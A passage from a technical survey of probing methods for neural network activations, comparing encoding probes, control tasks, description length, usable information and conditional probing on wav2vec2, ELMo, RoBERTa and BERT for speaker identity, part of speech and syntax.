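Ivanova and colleagues warn, however, that a much more complex set of features will probably fit better just because it is more complex. Their extreme example is a set that records every letter of every word in a sentence. It would almost certainly predict activations better than a set of syntactic labels, but would reveal little about how the network represents sentences. If one set determines the other, a probe with unlimited flexibility can compute the second from the first, so comparing them is pointless.

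Shen and colleagues apply this method to wav2vec2. They describe each frame by a row of numbers made up of five blocks:

- acoustics: 25 measurements over 20 milliseconds of sound, including loudness, pitch and the resonances that distinguish vowels;
- phonetics: the estimated probabilities of the phones;
- speaker: a one-hot vector, with one column for each speaker;
- lexicon: a vector of 100 numbers for the word being spoken, which is the same wherever the word occurs;
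- syntax: grammatical properties of the word and its sentence.

A ridge regression then predicts the activations of one layer from these rows. Its weights have the same formula as those of a decoding probe, but with features and activations swapped, so each of the 768 activations has its own column of weights. Shen and colleagues use cross-validation to choose λ, the strength of the penalty, from nine values between 0.001 and 100,000. They then predict the activations of the test frames and compute the unexplained variance.

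To get the ablation gap for speaker identity, they remove the whole speaker block, choose λ again and refit the regression. They repeat this for the acoustics and phonetics blocks, and for pairs of blocks.

Unlike the decoding scores, these gaps are comparable, because each is a fraction of the same total variance, the variance of the activations at one layer. They still depend on the scale of the individual activations. The random choice of frames made little difference. For the base model, Shen and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten other random samples, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean differences in unexplained variance were less than 0.002 wide.

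### Three versions of the network

Shen and colleagues compared the base model with two versions trained further, one for speech recognition and one for speaker identification. They trained the speaker-identification version themselves, on the 100-hour portion of LibriSpeech.

At every layer of the base and speech-recognition models, leaving out either acoustics or phonetics raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did. So even at layer 12 of the base model, where a probe predicts the speaker with 94.5% accuracy, the acoustic features (25 simple measurements of the sound) contribute more to reconstructing the activations than the speaker's identity does.

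The difference in complexity that worried Ivanova and colleagues is unlikely to explain this result. The speaker block is the largest of the three, with 251 columns against 25 for acoustics and about 40 for phonetics. It also describes speaker identity completely, because each speaker has a column and the regression can therefore represent any average difference between speakers. The 25 acoustic measurements leave out a lot about a sound.

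The regression can't represent an effect that depends on speaker and phone together, such as the way one reader pronounces a particular vowel. If the activations contain such effects, the regression leaves them in the unexplained variance and doesn't attribute them to any block.

Training for speech recognition reduced the contribution of speaker identity. In the upper layers, it also increased the contribution of phonetics and reduced that of acoustics. This makes sense, since a transcript should be the same whoever reads the text aloud. A probe could still predict the speaker from the top layers with above-baseline accuracy. However, this accuracy fell towards the end of the network, whereas in the base model it rose. Shen and colleagues found the same effect of speech-recognition training in larger models and other architectures.

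The speaker-identification model is the most extreme case. In layers 9 to 12, the full regression explained most of the variance. From about layer 7 onwards, leaving out acoustics or phonetics made almost no difference, but leaving out the speaker raised the unexplained variance to nearly 1, the value you would get by predicting the average activations for every frame. The four remaining blocks together therefore explained almost nothing.

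Yet a probe could still predict phones from these layers with accuracy well above the baseline. Shen and colleagues' claim that the top layers encode speaker identity "to the exclusion of any other information" is too strong given their own decoding results. The layers do contain information about phones, but it accounts for a very small part of the variance.

It is also unclear how far this result applies to other speaker-identification models. The near-total dominance of speaker identity has so far appeared only in a network that Shen and colleagues tested on the speakers it had learned to tell apart. If training had moved all of a speaker's frames close to a single point, a regression with one column per speaker would reproduce them almost perfectly. Shen and colleagues also tested a public speaker-identification model that had been further trained on a different collection of recordings,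 VoxCeleb. Its results on LibriSpeech were much like those of the base model, which they suggest could be because LibriSpeech is unlike that model's training data or because the training procedure was different.

### Block size and overlap

Removing a block takes away information, but it also gives the regression fewer inputs, which alone could change the error. To separate the two effects, Shen and colleagues shuffled a block instead of removing it, so that each frame received the values of another frame. This kept the number of columns the same, but the values were no longer related to the activations. They tested the base and speaker-identification models on a single random sample. The results closely followed those from removing the blocks, so the gaps come mostly from the lost information.

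This control doesn't address the problem Ivanova and colleagues warned about, because a more detailed description of a feature contains more usable information as well as more columns. When Shen and colleagues replaced the phone probabilities with a one-hot code for a single phone, the activations became harder to predict. The measured contribution of phonetics therefore depends partly on how one describes phones, just as it depends on the size of the block. For this reason, Shen and colleagues consider comparisons of one feature across several models more reliable than comparisons between features.

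The gap for speaker identity could also be small because other feature blocks carry some of the same information. Shen and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to predict the speaker from the other features. Its accuracy was 6.1% using acoustics, 0.8% using phonetics and 7.1% using both, against a baseline of about 0.4%. Since these features identify the speaker so poorly, correlation between features is probably not the main reason the decoding scores and the contributions disagree. The disagreement comes mostly from the difference in scale.

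But the 7.1% accuracy is a decoding score, so it does not prove that the overlap is small. If a classifier could tell from pitch only whether the reader was a man or a woman, it would still have to guess among about 125 people. It would be right 0.8% of the time, even if men's and women's activations differed greatly. The joint ablation of acoustics and speaker measures their shared variance more directly.

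Gubian and colleagues found that the directions separating speakers in wav2vec2's activations are nearly perpendicular to those separating phones, which also suggests little overlap between the two. Phones and tones overlapped more. Of the three languages studied, the overlap was greatest in Thai, where a syllable's phones predict its tone best, and smallest in Mandarin, where they predict it least. Gubian and colleagues acknowledge that three languages are too few to establish a rule, but the order is what one would expect if features that are correlated in speech also share directions in the activations.

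## Part of speech and word identity in ELMo and RoBERTa

In the speech recordings, phones carried almost no information about the speaker, but in written text, as in the constructed example with W and G, most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can do well just by recognising the word. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, trained a linear probe on the input layer of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. This layer does not combine a word with its neighbours, yet the probe chose the correct part of speech, out of 17, for 90.8% of words. A probe needs the rest of the sentence only for words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb.

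Researchers have tried to solve this problem while still using decoding, first by measuring how well a probe can memorise words, then by scoring probes in bits, and finally by giving the probe the word in advance. Much of this work uses ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 computes a vector for each word from that word alone, and layers 1 and 2 combine that vector with the rest of the sentence.

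### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that they could learn only by memorising words. They started from English sentences labelled with 45 parts of speech. For each distinct word they drew one label at random, with common labels more likely, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Cat" might become a preposition and "the" a past-tense verb. No rule of grammar connects these labels, so the probe has to learn each word's label separately, and it can only guess for words that were not in its training data. They then define

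selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They compared linear probes with probes that are themselves small neural networks, with a hidden layer of units between the activations and the prediction. The results for layer 1 of ELMo were:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
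| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds only 0.1 points on the real labels but more than 20 on the random ones. The probe's 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the activations, since a probe that can memorise this much might have reached a high score in many other ways. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a common way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably help. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units did help, with almost no loss of accuracy.

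Selectivity also changed the comparison of ELMo's layers. Earlier studies had found that probes predict part of speech slightly better from layer 1 than from layer 2, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe gave the same result, with accuracies of 97.2% and 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0) because its accuracy on random labels fell from 71.2% on layer 1 to 65.2% on layer 2. Words are evidently harder to identify from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do slightly better on layer 1 because it makes words easier to identify, not because it represents part of speech better.

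This is a plausible hypothesis, but selectivity can't confirm it, because it doesn't remove the contribution of word identity from the real score. Suppose a layer encoded each word's usual part of speech and nothing else. A linear probe would predict about 90% of the real labels correctly, but it would do much worse on the random labels. Knowing that "cat" is usually a noun barely helps predict its random label, because thousands of other nouns have their own random labels. The probe would mainly be right on the few very common words that dominate their category, such as "the" among determiners. Selectivity would therefore be high even though the layer contained no information about the rest of the sentence. A control task can detect a probe that memorises individual words, but not activations that already group words by their usual category.

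It is also unclear whether accuracy on random labels measures the probe alone. The same linear probe scored six points lower on layer 2 than on layer 1, so the score depends on the activations too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels test only the probe, because its results conflict for a probe that works by prompting the language model. This probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper indicated the opposite.

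Selectivity is no better than accuracy for comparing two features, because each feature needs its own control task. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, which linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe was 89.0% accurate on the real task and 82.4% accurate on the control task, a selectivity of only 6.6. But learning which of three rules applies to a word is probably easier than learning which of 45 labels it has. The difference between 6.6 and 26.0 may therefore come more from the control tasks than from ELMo.

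Control tasks are still used, however. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part of speech in the same way.

### Information in bits

Accuracy measures only how often the probe's top choice is correct. Most probes also give each label a probability, which can be scored in bits. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, the loss is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. The average loss measures the uncertainty that remains when the probe uses the activations. Without activations, the best prediction is the overall frequency of each label, and the average loss is the entropy of the labels. The difference between the two averages is the information gained from the activations.

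In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that probing should estimate this. For English part of speech, they measured an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, another language model, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so it extracted 3.38 bits. A worse probe would leave more uncertainty, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. They conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language. They add that random labels make language unnaturally simple because each word always gets the same label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

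Processing a sentence cannot add information about its parts of speech. If no two sentences produce the same activations, processing doesn't lose any either, because one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. This is true of every layer, and even of an untrained network, as long as different sentences produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the network.

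Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes are imperfect. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations determine the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information as the word's vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages tested, BERT's estimated advantage was zero or negative, which the researchers attribute to the limited training data. The measured bits depend on how easily a probe can learn the feature from the activations, and Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a proper definition of this "ease of extraction".

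### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by counting the bits needed to convey the probe as well as the labels. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a trained probe's probabilities to compress the labels, but Bob needs the same probe to decode them, so her message has to convey it somehow.

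One method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly, and charges less for a weight whose exact value matters little. Another, the online code, never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on what he has received. She uses the probe's probabilities to send him the next portion, they both retrain on everything so far, and so on until he has all the labels. The total length is

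L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in portion i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i portions. A feature that a probe can learn from a few examples has a short code.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. With the variational code, they found:

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
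|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, since a random label depends only on the word, while a real one sometimes depends on the sentence. But to learn the random labels the probe has to store a separate fact for every word, which makes the code longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Description length also gave a more stable comparison of layers 1 and 2, whose order by accuracy changed with the probe's random starting weights.

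The code is shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2, so description length favours layer 1, while selectivity favours layer 2. But this difference in code length doesn't settle the question Hewitt and Liang raised. If words are easier to identify from layer 1, a probe can use them to predict part of speech, which also shortens the code.

Description lengths can't be directly compared across features either. In other experiments, on a different version of ELMo, Voita and Titov measured 209 kilobits for part of speech at layer 1 and 80 for dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. But the training data contained about 2,070,000 part-of-speech labels and only 204,000 dependency labels. This works out to 0.10 bits per label for part of speech and 0.39 for dependency labels, which reverses the order. Dividing by the number of labels doesn't fully solve the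 problem, because the bits needed to learn the task are spread over more labels in a larger dataset. The method is still used to study one feature at a time, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an implementation.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define ease of extraction differently, by fixing in advance which probes are allowed. Call this family of probes V. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average cost, in bits, that any probe in V can reach when it predicts the label Y from the input X, and H_V(Y) the lowest cost without any input. The usable information is

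I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Their main example, which resembles Alain and Bengio's lion, is an encrypted message. The message has as much Shannon information about its topic as the original text, because Shannon's definition allows unlimited computation, but decrypting it creates usable information. A network's layers can also create usable information, so the amount can differ between layers even when the Shannon information does not. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information.

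The amount now depends on V as well as on the activations. Suppose a layer has two independent activations, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is whether they have the same sign. A linear probe can extract 0 bits about the label, while a probe with a hidden layer can extract the full 1 bit, and each value is correct for its own family of probes.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that the usable information from Z to Y generally differs from that from Y to Z, whereas Shannon information is the same both ways. Xu and colleagues prove that if the target is a list of numbers and V contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a certain fixed size, then usable information, in natural-logarithm units rather than bits, equals R² multiplied by the target's total variance. When the target is the activations,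 this is the variance that an encoding probe explains. Decoding and encoding probes therefore measure the same kind of quantity in opposite directions, and a large value in one direction does not imply a large value in the other.

### Conditional probing

None of these scores separates part of speech from word identity. Training one probe on the activations and another on the word's vector, then subtracting their scores, can be misleading. Suppose a layer records part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, such as "walk" as a noun. Such cases are rare, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one on the word vectors, and the difference would be negative. This would suggest that the layer adds nothing, even though it contains the part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack.

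Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the word vector to both probes. Let B be the word's vector from the input layer (the baseline) and φ its activations at a later layer. One probe receives B followed by φ, and the other receives B followed by zeros, so that both have the same number of inputs. The difference in their costs estimates

I_V(φ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ)

This is the usable information the activations add when the probe already has the word vector. Subtracting the baseline instead gives H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | φ).

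On ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for part of speech at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving layer 1's lead. Hewitt and Liang's suspicion therefore seems partly right, because much of that lead came from information that the word vectors already contained.

The change is clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above the input layer. Hewitt and colleagues report the uncertainty left by each probe, which is enough to calculate both measures. A probe on the word vectors alone left about 0.34 bits of uncertainty.

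| RoBERTa layer | Left by the layer alone | Left by layer and word vector | Baseline subtracted | Baseline conditioned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Part-of-speech information falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but by only 3% when measured by conditioning. The upper layers keep nearly all the part-of-speech information that the sentence adds, and the word vector can supply most of what they lose. Adding the word vector to the probe's input lowers the remaining uncertainty by 0.045 bits at layer 12, compared with 0.008 bits at layer 4.

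Small differences between these numbers may be noise. Adding an input should never raise the uncertainty, because the best probe could ignore it. Yet when Hewitt and colleagues probed layer 4 for the sentiment of a sentence, adding the word vectors raised the uncertainty from 0.545 to 0.549 bits. If errors of this size also occur for part of speech, the remaining fall of 0.007 bits between layers 4 and 12 could be due to chance variation in training. But the difference between that fall and the fall of 0.044 bits under subtraction is too large to explain this way.

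### What the baseline leaves out

The result of conditioning depends on how the word is represented. Pimentel and colleagues used two baselines for English: fastText vectors and vectors that the probe learned from scratch for each word. They subtracted these baselines rather than conditioning on them, but the same problem arises. Although both kinds of vector identify the word, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about part of speech and the learned vectors left 0.64. BERT's advantage was therefore 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.41 over the learned vectors. The learned vectors presumably do worse because they provide no useful information about words missing from the training data.

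The restriction to linear probes causes a similar problem. A later layer might rearrange a word's vector, without using the rest of the sentence, so that a linear probe can find the word's usual part of speech more easily. Conditional probing would count this as information the layer adds.

A baseline also accounts only for the confounds it includes, and neighbouring words are easy to leave out. After "the", for example, "walk" is almost certainly a noun. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random ones, so that the upper layers mixed neighbouring words without having learned any grammar. Part-of-speech accuracy was 91.3% for the word vectors, 95.7% for the random layers and 97.8% for layer 1 of the trained network. Random mixing of neighbouring words thus produced about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the word vectors.

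The 0.22 bits that ELMo's layer 1 adds may therefore be partly information about which words are nearby. Hewitt and colleagues' definition allows any number of baselines, so one could add the neighbours' vectors to the baseline and measure again. But if the baseline contained the whole sentence, the activations could add no Shannon information, by Pimentel and colleagues' argument. They could add usable information only if the network had made part of speech easier for the chosen probes to extract.

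### Whether bits are a common scale

Bits look like a common unit for different features. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) argue in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that usable information allows many kinds of comparison on a common scale, including between different sets of inputs and labels, as long as the family of probes stays the same. Ethayarajh also helped develop conditional probing. Their study measures how much product listings on Etsy help to predict whether an AI agent would select the product. They found a rise of 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, which they describe as over 40% of the largest possible rise. The percentage helps because it's hard to tell whether 0.143 bits is a lot without knowing the maximum.

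The maximum score differs between features, because a probe cannot remove more uncertainty about a label than there was to begin with. At layer 4 of RoBERTa, conditional probing gives more bits for dependency labels (0.87) than for part of speech (0.23), but the layer removed a larger share of the uncertainty about part of speech. The word vectors had left 1.47 bits of uncertainty about dependency labels, of which the layer removed 60%, and only 0.34 bits about part of speech, of which it removed 67%. Pimentel and colleagues' results for English, which include information from the word itself, show the same reversal. BERT gave 4.03 of 4.48 bits for dependency labels (90%) and 3.38 of 3.61 for part of speech (94%).

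One could reply that the comparison should use bits rather than percentages. Dividing the bits by the label's entropy gives the percentage, which Pohl and colleagues call sensitivity. Dividing them by the entropy of the activations gives what they call specificity. Two features at the same layer have the same activation entropy, so the one with more bits also has the higher specificity.

This is a good argument for Shannon information, but it doesn't apply to probe scores. Usable information from activations to labels can differ from usable information from labels to activations, so it is not a fraction of the variation in the activations. If the activations determine the sentence, their entropy and the Shannon information they contain about each feature are the same at every layer. Specificity would then also be the same at every layer, so we couldn't use it to learn what the network had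 done with the sentence.

Bits also don't measure the size of a feature's effect. In the constructed example with features A and B, a linear probe gets 1 bit about B and roughly 0.49 bits about A. Rescaling B's activation leaves both figures unchanged, although it can raise B's share of the variance from almost none to almost all.

For layer 1 of ELMo, conditional probing gives 1.00 bit for dependency labels and 0.22 for part of speech. The layer therefore removes more uncertainty about dependency labels than about part of speech, beyond what the word vectors already removed, but this doesn't show that dependency labels account for more of the activations. The two amounts may also overlap, because a word's part of speech helps to predict its grammatical role. Subjects, for instance, are usually nouns or pronouns. Conditioning on part of speech as well would remove this overlap, but the result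 would still measure the reduction in uncertainty about a label, not the label's share of the activations.

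## Syntax and vocabulary in BERT and wav2vec2

A word's part of speech is largely predictable from the word itself. The structure of a sentence should be harder to predict from its vocabulary, because it depends on how the words connect. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The subject of "was" is "chef", although "store" is right next to the verb. Probes can predict many such connections from BERT's activations, but they may be using cues that correlate with sentence structure, such as which words occur and how close together they are.

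### The structural probe

Linguists draw these connections as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "was" is at distance 1 from "chef" and distance 4 from "store". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether activations reproduce these distances. Their probe takes the activations hᵢ and hⱼ for words i and j, multiplies their difference by a matrix B, and squares the length of the result: d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)). Training adjusts B to bring these values as close as possible to the tree distances, over all pairs of words in each training sentence. For a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning connect all the words using the set of links with the smallest total predicted distance, and the score is the percentage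 of correct links.

They reported these scores on newspaper text:

| Source of the predicted tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo, layer 0 (words without context) | 26.8% |
| A random network on top of ELMo's layer 0 | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

Word order alone is enough to recover almost half of the links, and a random network that mixes neighbouring words recovers more. BERT does much better than either, which Hewitt and Manning take as evidence that it embeds whole syntax trees in the geometry of its activations. But the score doesn't separate grammar from knowledge of which words tend to go together. A probe might link "ate" to "apple" because people eat apples.

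The probe also doesn't measure how much of the activations syntax accounts for. Hewitt and Manning found that adding rows to the probe's matrix brings no further gain beyond 64 to 128 rows. The number of rows is a number of directions, and the activations may vary a lot or very little along each one. Syntax therefore doesn't necessarily account for a tenth of BERT-large's activations just because the probe needs about a tenth as many rows as the 1,024 activations per word. In the constructed example with features A and B, feature B had its own direction but accounted for only 0.005% of the variance.

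### Sentences with nonsense words

Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" uses English grammar with many invented words, as in "the slithy toves did gyre and gimble in the wabe". Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used the same idea to test whether probes rely on the meanings of words. They trained probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences, then tested them on 1,398 sentences of web text after replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words in the same grammatical form. A plural noun, for instance, became an invented plural noun. The syntax trees stayed the same, so probes that relied only on grammar should have scored as well as they did on the original sentences.

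Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with two probes. The first was a simple parser that learns distances that produce the correct tree. On the nonsense sentences, its percentage of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. With BERT, the parser still scored 20.4 points higher than with a baseline that combined fastText word vectors and numbers for each word's position.

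The second was the structural probe, which they scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and outputs the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. On ordinary sentences, BERT beat this baseline by 0.078 and RoBERTa by 0.074. On nonsense sentences, these leads shrank to 0.037 and 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

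The probes had evidently relied in part on familiar words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes themselves may have caused the result. Training on ordinary sentences doesn't discourage a probe from using vocabulary cues, even if the activations also encode grammar more independently of vocabulary. Training the probes on nonsense sentences too would be fairer, but the researchers had too few invented words to do this.

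Language models tend to split unfamiliar words into pieces, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece's activations, which may also have contributed to the drop. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations for the first piece can't reflect a later ending, such as a plural "s". This might be one reason why GPT-2 did worst.

Even a perfect score on the nonsense sentences would be limited evidence, because these probes predict a simplified kind of syntax. Five words can form only 125 trees if the links have no direction or label, and some of those trees are much more common than others. Adding directions and labels raises the number of possible trees to over a billion.

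### The distance between subject and verb

The nonsense test replaces words without changing their positions, so it can't show how much a probe relies on position. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, generated 80,000 simple sentences to study position and other influences separately. They tested the structural probe and an extension that also predicts each link's direction and type, using activations from BERT-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Both probes were trained on ordinary web text.

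Inserting adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates a subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words was enough to lower the accuracy for the subject-verb link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the adverbs don't change the grammatical relation between "mouse" and "moves".

The distance between two words affected the probes' accuracy even more than the complexity of the sentence. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the pair "fox protects" is the most deeply embedded, but its words are adjacent. "Mouse" and "moves" belong to the main clause and are furthest apart. The probes did better on the inner pairs than on the outer ones, but deeper embedding lowered accuracy when Diego-Simón and colleagues kept the distance constant.

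A single extra noun could also cause the probe to make errors. In "some neighbours by some boys rest", it tended to link "rest" to both "neighbours" and "boys", and it produced more wrong trees than correct ones for sentences of this type. It made fewer errors when one noun was singular and the other plural, presumably because the verb then agreed only with the subject. BERT, which uses context from both directions, was less prone to these errors than the left-to-right models.

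A word's predictability made almost no difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore expect probes to work better on nonsensical sentences than on long-range or deeply nested links. The nonsense-word test changed something else, so its result need not conflict with this one. An unexpected "baker" is still a familiar noun, whereas an invented word is new to the model, which has to infer the word's category from its ending and its neighbours.

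The preference for nearby words may come from the probe rather than the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in the training sentences connect adjacent words, so a probe can reduce its error by favouring them. But they say the models may also fail to represent some long-range links, or represent them in a way that a linear probe can't recover. On natural text, the probes still did far better than a baseline that used only word distance, so distance alone doesn't explain their score.

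### Bags of words for speech models

Speech models must identify words before they can represent how the words connect. In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models represent syntax, using 24,592 utterances from LibriSpeech and 27,496 spoken image captions. For each utterance, they averaged the model's activations over time, then used ridge regression to predict the depth of the utterance's syntax tree. The tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, and its depth is the number of levels.

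They fitted the same regression to a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs in the utterance and ignores word order. These counts can help predict the depth of a syntax tree even though they don't contain the tree itself. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, and words such as "because" and "that" often introduce another clause.

The speech models predicted depth best from their middle to deep layers. Adding the word count to the activations improved the predictions from the middle layers, making them better than those from the bag of words. In a second test, the researchers removed the words from the trees and tried to predict how similar the remaining structures were from how similar the activations were. The middle layers of the speech models came close to BERT on this test.

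*Wave to Syntax* concludes that speech models encode a moderate amount of syntax, most of it entangled with vocabulary. The word "most" goes beyond the evidence, because it rests on comparing the scores of separate probes. Two probes can score equally well while using different information, which is why Hewitt and colleagues turned to conditional probing. Activations plus a word count beat the bag of words. The bag's counts already add up to the word count, so this result also suggests that the activations contain some information about structure that the words alone do not.

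### Predicting activations from syntax and word vectors

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen and colleagues used an encoding probe to measure what syntax adds to a regression that already includes the words. They followed the same procedure as for speaker identity, but left out the syntax block, the lexicon block or both. They tested BERT and the base and speech-recognition versions of wav2vec2. The BERT data consisted of about 180,000 words or pieces of words.

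The lexicon block is the word's fastText vector, with 100 numbers. The syntax block contains two labels, for part of speech and grammatical role, and four numbers: the word's depth in the tree, its position in the sentence, the depth of the whole tree and the number of words in the sentence. To see how much the blocks overlap, Shen and colleagues tried to predict each of these six features from the word vectors:

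| Feature in the syntax block | Score from word vectors |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 62.8% accuracy |
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 41.7% accuracy |
| Word's depth in the tree | R² = 0.030 |
| Word's position in the sentence | R² = 0.012 |
| Depth of the whole tree | R² = 0.012 |
| Number of words | R² = 0.009 |

The word vectors help predict the two labels but explain at most 3% of the variance in the numbers, so most of the syntax block is new information for a regression that already has the word vectors.

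In all three models, leaving out either block raised the unexplained variance, and leaving out the lexicon raised it more. If the syntax block contained only information already in the word vectors, leaving it out would have made no difference, as with G in the constructed example. Each block therefore contributes something the other cannot replace, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the results do not support the hypothesis that syntactic decodability is due entirely to vocabulary.

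### Whether the vectors capture the words

This argument refutes the hypothesis only if the lexicon block fully describes which word is present. Otherwise, the syntax block can explain variance that is due to the missing word information. In the constructed example x = W, the word group W determines the activation and the grammatical category G contributes nothing. Suppose the regression receives only a noisy measure of W, V = W + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. V alone explains 80% of the variance, G alone explains 64%, and the two together explain 85%. Leaving out G therefore raises the unexplained variance by 0.05, and leaving out V raises it by 0.21. The example shows the same pattern as BERT and wav2vec2, a gap for both features and a larger one for vocabulary, even though syntax contributes nothing to x.

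The 62.8% accuracy for part of speech suggests that the fastText vectors are imprecise in this way. Hewitt and colleagues' linear probe reached 90.8% using RoBERTa's input layer, which also represents each word without its context. The two experiments used different text and sampled it differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the 28-point difference makes it likely that many words have a usual part of speech that a linear regression can't recover from the 100 numbers in a fastText vector. The part-of-speech labels in the syntax block would then supply information about the word itself.

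BERT adds a vector for each word's position at its input, before any layer has combined the words. The activations therefore contain position information whether or not BERT computes any grammar, and word vectors barely predict position. Since Shen and colleagues removed the whole syntax block at once, the rise in unexplained variance could come partly from losing the word's position. A stricter test would put position in a separate block and give each common word its own column, as the speaker block did for each speaker.

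For text models, other evidence makes it unlikely that the syntactic information is only vocabulary. BERT still far outperformed word vectors and positions on nonsense sentences, and ELMo and RoBERTa added information about part of speech when the probe already had the word vector. The evidence for speech models is thinner, and consists mainly of the gap for the syntax block and the *Wave to Syntax* result for activations combined with a word count.

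### The size of the lexicon block

The ranking of the two blocks is less secure than the finding that both contribute. The lexicon block has four times as many columns as the acoustics block, which may inflate its gap. To check how much this matters, Shen and colleagues shortened the word vectors by principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with a smaller number of combinations that keep as much of their variance as possible. They then measured the lexicon's ablation gap again on the base version of wav2vec2:

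| Columns in the lexicon block | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 25 | about 57% |
| 10 | about 29% |

Shen and colleagues infer that a substantial part of the lexicon's measured contribution reflects the size of its block rather than lexical content alone. The control can't fully separate the two, because a shorter vector also distinguishes words less precisely. The gap was still growing between 25 and 100 columns, so a longer vector would probably have widened it further. The finding that vocabulary contributes more than syntax therefore depends on how each was represented.

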